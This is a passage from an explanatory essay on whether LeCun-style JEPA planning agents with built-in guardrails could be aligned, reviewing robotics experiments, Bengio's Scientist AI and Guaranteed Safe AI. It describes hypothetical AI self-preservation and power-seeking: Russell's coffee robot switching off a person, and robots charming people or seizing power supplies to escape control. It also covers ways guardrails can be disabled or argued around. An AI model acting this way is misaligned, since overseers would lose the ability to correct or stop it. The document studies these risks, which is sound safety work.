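Which rules apply depends heavily on how the system is used. The Act also lists as high-risk the safety components used to run road traffic or supply water, gas, heating or electricity, so a controller that keeps a power grid stable could qualify even without any machinery. Surgical robots fall under medical device law, and cars have their own approval system. A large chemical plant has to meet rules on preventing major accidents whatever software it uses. A planner that only schedules production in a chocolate factory might be subject to almost none of these rules.

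| System | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 | Other European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA controller for one kind of robot, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Almost certainly not | No | Machinery law; perhaps high-risk duties |
| JEPA planner for many industries, 10²⁴ FLOP | Open to dispute | No | Depends on each use |
| World model that makes images from text, 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably | No | Depends on each use |
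| Planner joined to a language model, more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, with a presumption of systemic risk | Yes | Depends on each use |

The last row is closest to what LeCun expects in the long run, because he thinks a human-level system will use language to communicate. So the most advanced versions might well come under existing rules. But if a company sold the planner and the language model as separate products, stricter rules might apply to the language model than to the planner, which decides what to do.

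The planner for many industries is the most worrying case. Machinery and high-risk rules would require its makers to consider whether it could crush a worker's hand or shut off a town's water, but they weren't designed to find out whether a system could deceive its overseers or acquire resources. In Europe, the duties for models with systemic risk come closest to addressing those dangers. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so a dangerous prototype in a laboratory might come under none of these rules.

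Legislators expected the thresholds to go out of date. The Commission can change the European ones without a new law, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should update its definitions. But lowering a threshold would be a clumsy way to reach small planners. To include the largest V-JEPA 2, it would have to fall below 5.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would also cover many harmless models. A test of what a system can do would better separate small planners from harmless models, if regulators know which companies to ask.

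## How a planning agent with built-in guardrails works

How dangerous a powerful planner would be depends largely on how its guardrails affect its choice of actions. LeCun's fullest description of his design is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he calls a position paper. He says that others had already proposed almost all of the ideas and that he was assembling them into a consistent whole.

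### The planning loop

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. Its camera takes an image, x. A neural network called the encoder turns the image into a summary, s₀, which is a list of numbers. Ideally, the summary includes where the cup is and leaves out the wallpaper pattern.

Another network, the predictor, takes a summary and a possible action and produces a summary of the situation that would follow. The robot can feed each prediction back into the predictor to work out the effects of a sequence of actions before it moves. A cost module gives every predicted summary a score, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort". An optimiser then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

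In symbols, for a plan of T steps:

- Encoder: s₀ = Enc(x)
- Predictor: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)
- Choice of actions: a* = argmin Σ C(sₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

Here aₜ is the action at step t and C is the cost. "Argmin" means the sequence of actions that makes the sum as small as possible.

The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then takes a new image and plans again. If the cup slips, the next plan starts from the cup's new position. Engineers have used this loop, called "model predictive control", for decades. LeCun's version differs mainly in that the machine learns the predictor and part of the cost function from data.

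If every module is smooth enough, the optimiser can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost, and keep adjusting the plan to lower it. Otherwise it can try many plans. One popular method draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the best few, draws a new batch close to those, and repeats.

The world is never fully predictable, so LeCun would give the predictor an extra input that stands for whatever the agent can't know, such as whether another driver will stop at a junction. Different values of this input lead to different predicted futures, and the planner can look for the plan with the best average result or the least bad worst case. But the number of futures grows very fast with each step. Two possibilities at each of 20 steps produce more than a million futures, so the planner could check only some of them.

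Long plans also need several levels of detail. LeCun's example in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of his Harvard talk, is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reduce the distance to Paris, and its first step is to get to the airport. That step becomes the goal for the next level, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Each level has its own predictor, and the guardrails apply at every level.

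### What the cost module contains

The cost of a predicted situation has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and the agent can't change. TC is the trainable cost, or critic. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms. For example, the intrinsic cost is u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, where the u's are weights.

For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic terms that penalize excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. Other terms could reward curiosity or penalize human pain. The guardrails are also intrinsic terms.

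LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". For example, an agent that tries to minimise its discomfort, and can also edit the part that measures discomfort, could set the measurement to zero, and outcomes would then no longer affect its choices. Fixing the intrinsic cost prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that engineers chose the right terms. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes choosing those terms as the central difficulty.

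The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs from the agent's stored record of past situations and the costs that followed them. A robot at the top of a staircase isn't damaged yet, but a trained critic would predict a high cost because falls have followed similar situations. This lets the agent account for consequences beyond the last step of its plan, but it also makes protection against distant harm depend on a learned estimate, even though the guardrail itself is fixed.

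The configurator prepares the other modules for each task. It selects what information the encoder extracts, sets subgoals and chooses the weights in the cost function. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

If the configurator can set a guardrail's weight to zero, it can disable the guardrail without changing its rule. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control. He suggests adjusting only the weights, but that would still let the configurator disable a guardrail. Engineers would have to keep the guardrails' weights fixed as well as their rules, or at least set a minimum weight above zero.

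### Penalties, hard constraints and a coffee robot

A guardrail can be a penalty, which makes a forbidden plan more expensive, or a hard constraint, which removes the plan from the search altogether:

- Penalty: minimise the task cost plus λ for a violation
- Hard constraint: minimise the task cost, considering only plans with no violation

Here λ is the size of the penalty.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, illustrated the difference with an example in a 2019 Facebook argument with LeCun and others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument. "Instrumental convergence" means that the same means, such as staying switched on, tend to be useful for very different goals.

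Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If pressing the button doesn't reduce its reward, the robot's best plan always includes pressing it, however small the chance of interruption. This is true even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

Suppose that failing to deliver the coffee costs 100, the person has a 10% chance of switching the robot off, and pressing the button costs 1 because it takes time. Leaving the person alone then has an expected cost of 10, and pressing the button has a cost of 1. These are the robot's choices under different guardrails:

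| Guardrail | Cost of failing | Leave the person alone | Press the button | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 | Press |
| Penalty of 5 | 100 | 10 | 6 | Press |
| Penalty of 50 | 100 | 10 | 51 | Leave alone |
| Penalty of 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 51 | Press |
| Hard constraint | 1,000 | 100 | Not allowed | Leave alone |

A penalty of 50 keeps the robot from pressing the button for an ordinary cup of coffee, but with these numbers the robot presses it whenever the loss from failure is greater than 510. The hard constraint prevents this however important the coffee is.

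Engineers could make a penalty just as reliable by limiting the task cost. If the task cost of failure can never exceed 100, the risk of being switched off can never outweigh a penalty of 100. But LeCun's planner adds up costs over every step, so the total for a long delay at a cost of 1 per step could exceed a single penalty of 500. The penalty might build up too if it applied at every step while the person was unconscious, so the result depends on how engineers write each term.

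A hard constraint works only if the prediction is right. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the button just sends the person out of the room, the robot detects no violation in its plan and presses the button at a cost of 1. A penalty would fail in the same way. A planner might also come to exploit its own prediction errors, but that is a separate problem.

Hard constraints are also awkward when predictions are uncertain. A robot carrying hot coffee always has some chance of tripping and burning somebody, so a ban on any risk of injury would rule out every plan. Engineers would have to permit a small risk, perhaps one in a million, and decide what the robot should do when no plan meets the limit. Stopping is usually safe for a coffee robot but not for a car on a motorway.

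A constraint rules out only the behavior it describes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who sided with LeCun, pointed out that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a forcefield without harming anyone trying to use it. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

### Which kind of guardrail LeCun describes

LeCun replied to Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine "without some safeguard terms in the objective". He compared doing so to building a car without brakes. He also said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to protect itself. That is true, but the robot would still have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off before then.

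A guardrail written as a term in the agent's objective is a penalty. LeCun described guardrails this way in 2022, writing of "cost terms that implement safety guardrails" and adding all the terms together. Meta AI's summary of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, mentions "hard-coded behavioral constraints", but violating one only adds to the agent's discomfort. In the Harvard slides, guardrails are "immutable objective terms", and the planner minimises them together with the task cost over the whole predicted sequence.

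When he told Thompson that a system could "do nothing else" but accomplish its objective within its guardrails, he seemed to be describing hard constraints. The technical texts imply something weaker, that the machine can break a guardrail if the task is worth enough, unless the engineers choose the numbers well. Making the guardrails "immutable" doesn't prevent this, because a task worth more than 50 would still outweigh a fixed penalty of 50.

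LeCun could probably switch to hard constraints without much trouble. His paper treats satisfying constraints and minimising a cost as closely related, and an infinite penalty has the same effect as a ban. An optimiser that adjusts plans gradually would have difficulty with an infinite penalty, because the penalty gives it no slope to follow. But a planner that samples many plans could throw out the forbidden ones.

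His texts are harder to reconcile on who may change the guardrails. In the 2019 argument he said that objectives must be updatable, because nobody can foresee every bad effect, and that engineers could modify a machine's objective directly. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be subject to learning "nor to external modifications". He may have meant that only authorised engineers should be able to change it. Even so, if engineers can correct a guardrail after a mistake, there must be some means of changing it, and they would have to keep the agent and everyone else from using it.

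### The contrast with training a language model

Developers make a language model safer mainly by training it further, for example on human feedback. The same network weights then produce the answer and determine whether it is safe. To use invented numbers, this training might reduce the share of dangerous requests that a model helps with from 40% to 0.01%, but it wouldn't rule out the last 0.01%. Companies often add separate filters that check requests and answers. These filters are closer to LeCun's guardrails.

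In his slides, LeCun calls for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In his design, a separate module checks the predicted results of every plan before the agent acts, and engineers can read and test the module's rules. This differs from fine-tuning, and he thinks it would make such agents much easier to control.

The slides also argue that language models can't be fixed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. Current models often correct mistakes in their working, and they could hardly complete tasks that take people many hours if the formula described them well.

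LeCun's agent would also rely on training more than his slogan suggests. Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with, so his paper adds a fast mode for familiar tasks. After planning a task, the agent trains another network, the policy, to produce the same actions directly from the current state: a₀ = A(s₀). Similarly, someone learning to drive thinks about every turn at first but later hardly needs to.

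In the fast mode, the agent chooses its action without consulting the world model or the cost. It would respect the guardrails only because it had learned to imitate plans that respected them, much as a language model refuses a request because it was trained to. The imitation could fail in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers could require a check before every action, but the fast mode would then lose some of the speed that makes it useful.

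### What researchers have built

The first well-known test on real robots was *V-JEPA 2*. Meta's researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The resulting planner controlled Franka arms, a common research robot, in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. It could pick up unfamiliar objects and place them elsewhere. But the researchers gave it images of intermediate goals, so people had already done some of the planning.

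In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers at Meta and several universities took this help away and gave the robot a single image of the final result. The original planner then failed completely at picking up and placing a cup or a box. The arm may first have to move away from its final position to get the cup, but a planner that compares everything with the final image tends to take the direct route and leave the cup behind.

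The researchers added a second predictor, which they trained on stretches of movement lasting up to four seconds. It plans a rough route through intermediate summaries, and the original predictor works out the small movements needed to reach the next one. This is a simple, two-level version of LeCun's journey to Paris. They ran 50 trials with each object and 35 with drawers:

| Robot controller | Cup | Box | Drawer |
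|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 planner, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2 planner, two levels | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0.5-DROID | 68% | 36% | Not reported |

Octo and π0.5-DROID are "vision-language-action" models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. π0.5-DROID received its goals in words instead of as an image, so the comparison isn't exact. It did almost as well as the two-level planner with cups but much worse with boxes. The planner learned from about 77 times less data, which somewhat supports LeCun's view that world models learn efficiently.

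Longer tasks remain difficult. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, the two-level planner succeeded 89% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away and 61% when it was 75 steps away. The single-level planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17%.

Larger models help too. In October, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) described a predictor with 8 billion parameters, the largest of its kind so far. The team trained it on about 15,000 hours of video from 23 public collections, covering 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm working from one goal image, success at grasping, lifting and placing objects rose with model size. Predictors with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

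The team found that the prediction error L falls with the computing power C used for training according to a formula:

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and A, α and γ are constants that the researchers estimate from smaller models. A company can use such a formula to forecast how good a larger model will be before paying for it. Models with lower prediction error also planned better. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could handle tasks that involved moving objects. Scale seems to help LeCun's architecture too, although he often criticises the industry for relying on scale.

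Better summaries may matter as much as size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its summaries around objects. It succeeded in 86.1% of attempts on a robot-arm benchmark, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2. Slot-JEPA scored 76.7% on placing objects, and V-JEPA 2.1 scored zero. Changing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall score to 58.3%, so part of the gap came from the predictor.

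*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, says that these models' ability to support planning "remains limited". It attributes part of the problem to the planner's cost function, which can have many local minima, meaning plans that look better than all similar plans but are still poor. For example, a robot in a maze may be close to the exit in a straight line but have a wall in the way. The researchers trained the summaries so that the distance between two of them reflected how many steps the journey would take, which is close to what LeCun wants from a critic. The best version solved 63% of small, unfamiliar mazes, compared with 54% for the best standard method.

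Other systems do very well on easier problems. Liu, Huang and colleagues built a planner that succeeded 85 to 100% of the time on four simulated tasks, but each goal was only 25 steps away (*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, 2026).

### The parts nobody has tested

The planners of Zholus and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the hierarchical study all minimise the distance between the predicted final summary and the summary of the goal image. Their cost formulas have no intrinsic cost and no guardrails, so nothing in them would make the arm slow down near a person's hand unless the hand changed the final picture. The experiments are therefore evidence that the planning loop works, but not evidence about the part of the design that LeCun relies on for safety.

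The planners also lack a good way to represent uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, points out that existing JEPA world models mostly predict a single future. A planner with only one prediction can't prepare for the worst case. Huang proposes predicting a range of futures and combining it with separate constraints, but has tested the idea only on a toy problem. Until something like this works on robots, a hard constraint would apply only to the predictor's single best guess.

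Human-level planning is a very long way from moving a cup. LeCun's yardstick is a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table without training. A robot with a 70% chance of moving each object successfully would move ten without a failure only about 3% of the time. If it got a second try at each, it would move all ten about 39% of the time, assuming it never broke anything.

The goals are also very simple. A picture can show a robot where to put a box, but it can't easily show a finished tax return or a company that customers trust. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains several levels of predictors together and plans better than a single level does, with less computing power. It leaves for future work goals given in words, learning from video without recorded actions, and testing whether the gains carry over to controlling a physical robot. A human-level planner would also need to choose its own subgoals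 over months, predict how people will react, and notice when its original goal no longer makes sense. No published JEPA system comes close to this.

Language models can handle much longer tasks than JEPA planners, at least in software, where METR measures their time horizons in hours. The best JEPA planners work over seconds or minutes. Mistakes are easier to recover from in software than in robotics, so the comparison somewhat favors language models. A large gap can also close quickly, as language models' progress since early 2025 shows.

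## Reasons such agents might be easier to align

LeCun's design has four features that might make a planner easier to align than a language model. Other researchers have tried some of them on simulated robots and cars, but nobody has tested his guardrails on real robots.

### An objective that people can read and replace

LeCun's guardrails are separate from the world model, so engineers could read them and also replace one without retraining the world model. To change a language model's behaviour, developers usually have to train it again, and they can't be sure what else will change.

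Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, gives a simple example. A simulated robot drives to a series of goals, using a JEPA world model trained on recordings. A second network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner tries to keep that distance above a safety margin. Changing only that margin, from zero to half a metre, reduced the share of episodes in which the robot broke the safety rule from 57% to 7%. However, with the half-metre margin the robot earned less than a third of the reward it earned at its best setting.

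A rule may be hard to choose well even when it is easy to change. On a more crowded course, a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres cut the failure rate from 37% to 13%, but half a metre raised it to 43%. At the widest margin, the planner often found no acceptable plan nearby, and it had no fallback.

*AnySafe* (2025) goes further and lets a user give a running robot a new limit by supplying a picture of the failure to avoid. This works only for images like those in the world model's training data. Engineers can therefore replace a rule without retraining the world model only if it already covers what the new rule is about.

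People may also learn less from reading the objective than they expect. The network that measures distance for a rule like "stay 20 centimetres from a hazard" is as opaque as any other, even though the rule is easy to understand. A rule against deceiving people would depend even more on a learned detector. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes several methods that learn the limit itself from examples of safe behaviour. These methods are useful where nobody can write down the rule, but they give up part of the advantage LeCun claims.

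### Limits that a prompt can't argue away

A cleverly worded request can sometimes get around a language model's safety training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes that malicious users still get dangerous knowledge from AI systems, including for cyberattacks, despite safety training and guardrails.

In LeCun's planner, a prompt would only set the task. If the code that applies the guardrails never reads the prompt, no wording can cause it to make an exception.

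Few JEPA planners take instructions in words, so there is little direct evidence about this. There is better evidence about unfamiliar situations, where trained behaviour can also break down. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of Nvidia's vision-language-action models to park a simulated car. It succeeded every time in replayed training episodes, but in new parking scenarios it succeeded 15.6% of the time and did something unsafe 77.1% of the time. A JEPA planner with explicit limits committed no violations in the same new scenarios. A model with more varied training would probably do better than Nvidia's, but the result shows how badly learned caution can transfer.

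The protection is weaker when the harm comes through another person. Suppose someone asks a human-level planner for a list of weaknesses in a hospital's computers. The guardrail forbids serious harm, so the planner has to predict what the person will do with the list. A convincing story about being the hospital's security consultant could change that prediction and lead the planner to break the rule, even though the prompt hadn't altered the rule itself.

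The planner would also lose this protection in its fast mode. Filters around a language model can provide some of the same protection, so the planner has an advantage only over a language model that relies on safety training alone.

### Checking the consequences before acting

Researchers have been testing for several years whether checking a planner's predictions makes it safer.

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) cited LeCun's 2022 design as a forerunner. They trained simulated robots on five tasks, such as driving to a target or pushing a box without hitting obstacles, with only camera images as input. The simulator gave a penalty whenever a robot did something unsafe. The agent learned to predict these penalties along with its rewards, and training adjusted the weight on the penalties according to how many the robot was receiving. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA,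 an earlier agent, with 94.3% less in penalties. LAMBDA also used safety penalties, so the improvement came from handling them better.

One of the comparison planners had a perfect simulator instead of a learned world model. It still had difficulty avoiding moving obstacles, because it planned only a short way ahead and had no learned estimate of how good or bad later states would be. This gives some support for the critic in LeCun's design, which is meant to supply such an estimate.

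Huang and colleagues also found that the quality of the world model greatly affected how far the agent could reduce safety violations. That fits LeCun's view that safety and ability improve together. However, their world model learned partly by reconstructing the camera image, which turned out to matter for safety. A JEPA is designed to leave out detail, and that detail might include hazards.

Kim and colleagues' parking system, from November 2026, is a more direct test of LeCun's approach because it uses a JEPA world model. It works roughly like this:

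- The world model predicts the results of a plan as abstract summaries. One added network turns these into positions for the vehicle, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
- The researchers measured the prediction errors on 1,000 trips that they had kept out of training. The system widens each predicted path enough to cover the errors on about 95% of those trips.
- The planner keeps only as much of a plan as leaves the vehicle able to brake to a safe stop. If the next part fails this test, the vehicle follows the last braking plan that passed.

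The hardest task was parking a tractor with a trailer, which can jackknife. Each system made 96 attempts:

| System | Parked successfully | Did something unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's model, fine-tuned | 3.1% | About 26% |
| JEPA planner with a penalty for predicted collisions | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| JEPA planner with the safety check removed | 60.4% | 34.4% |
| JEPA planner with the full safety check | 82.3% | 0% |

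The check made the planner both safer and more successful. The planner with a penalty did badly. This fits the earlier point that a penalty can fail where a hard constraint works, although that planner also predicted danger differently from the full system. When the researchers kept the check but stopped widening the paths, some unsafe episodes returned.

The full system had no violations in 288 attempts across three tasks, one of them in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. With that few attempts, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results, since it allows a 5% chance of failure for each plan. It covers errors in predicting motion but not in spotting obstacles. It also assumes that obstacles stay still and that new trips resemble the 1,000 in the sample.

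In all these experiments, people had decided what counted as unsafe and how to measure it. Huang and colleagues' simulator gave a signal for unsafe behaviour, Kim and colleagues' simulator labelled the unsafe areas, and Younger's robot had sensors that measured the distance to a violation. So the experiments test whether a planner can respect a limit that people have defined, but no simulator can label a permanent loss of human control. The agents also learned from examples of failure, and *SafeDreamer*'s robots had to cause some of those failures.

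Younger's results show that checking plans against a safety rule is useful, but that the system also needs a safe alternative when a plan fails the check. A violation followed shortly on about 0.04% of steps when the plan met the rule, and on about 3% when the plan broke it. Between 93% and 98% of all violations came after the system had predicted trouble. Even so, with margins of at least 10 centimetres, the best planner failed in 21% of episodes because it had nothing safe to do instead. Braking solves this for a slow car, but a system that runs a hospital or a power grid can't just stop.

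Predictions also help with safety only if they include the danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that safety controllers can behave unsafely when the model's learned summary of its observations leaves out the relevant fact. An ordinary camera usually doesn't show whether a pan is hot, so a planner that relies on one may not predict that a child handed the pan would be burned.

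*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, separates two failures that are easy to confuse. The engineers may have left a hazard out of the objective, in which case perfect predictions won't help, or they may have included it but the system underestimates it. The survey also warns that a planner could meet a limit on average harm by being harmless on 999 trips and disastrous on one.

More prediction doesn't always help either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gave language model agents guardrails that used a world model. Following the predictions strictly sometimes protected the agents, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also stop agents from finishing their tasks, and it required much more computing power. Because the agents were language models, the study is only indirect evidence about LeCun's planner, but it shows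 that developers can add this kind of check to today's systems without waiting for a new architecture.

### Motives absorbed from human writing

A language model learns by imitating text written by people who want to survive, win arguments and impress each other. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that the model picks up some of these drives. They think training on human feedback makes this worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the person rating them. They cite growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in current systems, including resistance to being shut down.

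A world model trained on video is less likely to acquire such motives. It may learn that people run from fires, but only as a fact about people. LeCun argues that machines won't want to dominate unless somebody builds in the desire. His argument is therefore more convincing for his own design than for language models, which learn from text written by humans, who he says have that desire.

But Bengio and colleagues also point to instrumental convergence, which can produce such behaviour without human writing. The coffee robot had a reason to press the button even though it had no human motives.

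The benefit could also shrink as the design becomes more capable. LeCun would include a language model for communication. Any motives it has absorbed may not matter much if it only puts finished plans into words, but they could influence the plan if it also suggests subgoals or interprets what users want. Human writing also contains a good deal of kindness and common sense, which a planner trained only on video would have to learn some other way.

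### Leventov's addition to the design

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI alignment, thinks a modified version of LeCun's hierarchical planner might be alignable. Byrnes had pointed out that such an agent might feel "torn" between its own aims and people's. Leventov replied that this could be useful, since people are torn in the same way all the time.

He suggests adding an "altruism controller" to track which cost terms account for each plan. Some terms would concern other people's welfare, and others things like energy, resources and curiosity. He expects practical terms to dominate small decisions, such as opening a kitchen cupboard to look for a knife. Plans for a whole day should depend mostly on people's welfare.

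Suppose that welfare terms normally account for 80% of the choice between daily plans. If they accounted for only 20% one morning, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level, or change the network that proposes actions. It would do the same in an entirely new situation. This monitoring depends on the first advantage, because engineers can measure how much a motive contributes only if it is a separate term, and such measurement is hard with a language model.

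Leventov would also add parts to the critic that judge whether a plan follows good scientific and ethical reasoning. A sceptic replied that it would be hard to know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov admits that the controller could fail, that a robot able to tamper with itself could change even its "immutable" costs, and that people disagree about ethics. He thinks the approach would need an enormous amount of new science, probably more than people could produce without help from an earlier AI system. He has shown that LeCun's design leaves room for extra safeguards, but he hasn't built or tested any.

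### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposed a family of systems with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system could affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must be true, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification.

For a power grid, the specification might require the chance of a major blackout to stay below one in a million a year. An AI system would propose a controller, and the verifier would have to establish that the controller met this limit before anyone could use it. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, so people could use a powerful AI system to search for proofs and a small, trusted program to check them.

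LeCun's design also has a world model and explicit limits, but it has no verifier to prove that a plan is safe. Even a proof would hold only as far as the world model was accurate. In the 2024 paper, the model is therefore meant to overestimate the possible effects where feasible.

The idea led to Safeguarded AI, a research programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, who led the paper, also led the programme at first, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists him as a technical adviser. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its work.

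The programme has since changed direction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, says the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for mathematical proof because AI had progressed faster than expected. It also says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is expected to end in late 2027.

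So the work continues with a narrower purpose. Software is a natural place to start, because programmers can say exactly what a program should do. According to the revised plan, directly proving that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be practical. The plan proposes training AI to find "certificates", mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. It also warns that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Those would need scrutiny, and so would LeCun's guardrails.

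Other researchers still hope to verify agents that learn. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic version of their world model as they learn, so that software can analyse it. The paper points to existing methods for measuring the error in such a simplified model, but it describes a vision for future research rather than a working system.

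### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio instead proposes a "Scientist AI" built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, with no preference about which are true. He compared the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about whether it rains.

Bengio's predictor, unlike LeCun's system, would still learn mostly from text. Software would first turn most sentences into records of who said what. "The bridge is safe" would become "the engineer said that the bridge is safe", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. The predictor could then learn that people lie or fear death without imitating them.

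The training process must also never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Otherwise the system could learn to make predictions that change the world in ways that earn more reward. Ordinary code outside the predictor would decide what to do with its answers. Before an answer is released, a guardrail would compare the predicted risk of a specified harm if the system gave that answer with the risk if it gave none, and withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

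Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous, and R is the largest of these shares. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure R or C.

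The proof is short, so the case depends on the reasons for thinking C and R are small. To cause a catastrophe from behind the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors would do this by chance, and that training gives no direct signal favouring them.

They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, attacks through cleverly written queries, or harm from scattered honest mistakes. Someone also has to define the harm. They say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", though they think the guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

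Like LeCun's design, this one keeps knowledge separate from goals, uses a learned model to predict consequences, and puts the safety rules outside that model. A JEPA world model that learns only from a fixed set of recordings may be fairly close to what Bengio wants, because its training doesn't reward it for changing the world.

But LeCun adds a planner that searches for actions to achieve a goal, and Bengio's safety argument depends on keeping goal-seeking out of the predictor and its training. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates the harm from one plan in a million. People who ask it about a few hundred plans will probably miss that one. A planner that compares millions is likely to find it, and may choose it because its predicted harm is so low. The error could occur without any goal-seeking in the predictor, so Bengio's proof does not rule it out. His result therefore gives some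 support for the safety of the world model in LeCun's design, but not for that of the complete agent.

Bengio also wants to build an agent from his predictor. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin that the predictor could first be used as a guardrail for existing AI agents, because predicting harm is enough to block a bad action. To build the agent, he would then ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said similar mathematics could provide the same kind of guarantee for such an agent.

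The paper that Bengio and his colleagues published in July doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. An agent that asked the predictor about many actions and took the one with the best answer would work much like LeCun's planner, so Bengio would have to show that choosing among so many predictions doesn't favour the mistaken ones.

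## Reasons such agents might be harder to align

LeCun's safety case depends on objectives and guardrails that he doesn't claim to know how to write. In the July 2025 conversation that Digital Watch transcribed, he called writing them "not a solved problem", but "not an infeasible problem either".

Steven Byrnes, who also expects planning agents to overtake language models, had examined the unsolved part two years earlier in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He went through everything LeCun's 2022 paper says about the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the agent's objective, and found only a few phrases about making the agent care for people. He argued that an agent built according to those phrases would probably try to escape human control.

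### Drives that make power useful

LeCun suggests giving the agent something like hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot designed to avoid running low on battery has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If it predicts that people might not plug it in, it could charm them into doing so, or take control of a power supply so that it doesn't need their help. Similarly, a robot that minimises pain has a reason to get away from anyone who might damage it, and a curious robot has a reason to get away from anyone who might leave it in a warehouse with nothing new to explore.

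This is instrumental convergence, which Russell's coffee robot illustrated. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's inference that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things that are useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad challenges arguments that rely on this idea. The inference is open to question for people, since money would help almost anyone achieve almost any goal, but many people don't spend their lives pursuing it.

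The inference is more reliable for LeCun's planner, which picks whichever plan has the lowest predicted cost. If taking over the power supply would lower that cost and the planner considers doing so, only another cost or a constraint can keep it from choosing that plan.

TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thinks LeCun, Russell and the others should have debated in 2019 how likely it is that gaining power would be an agent's easiest way to reach its goal. A robot that can only move its arm will almost never find a plan that gains it power, while a planner that runs a company, with a bank account and an internet connection, would find many more such plans.

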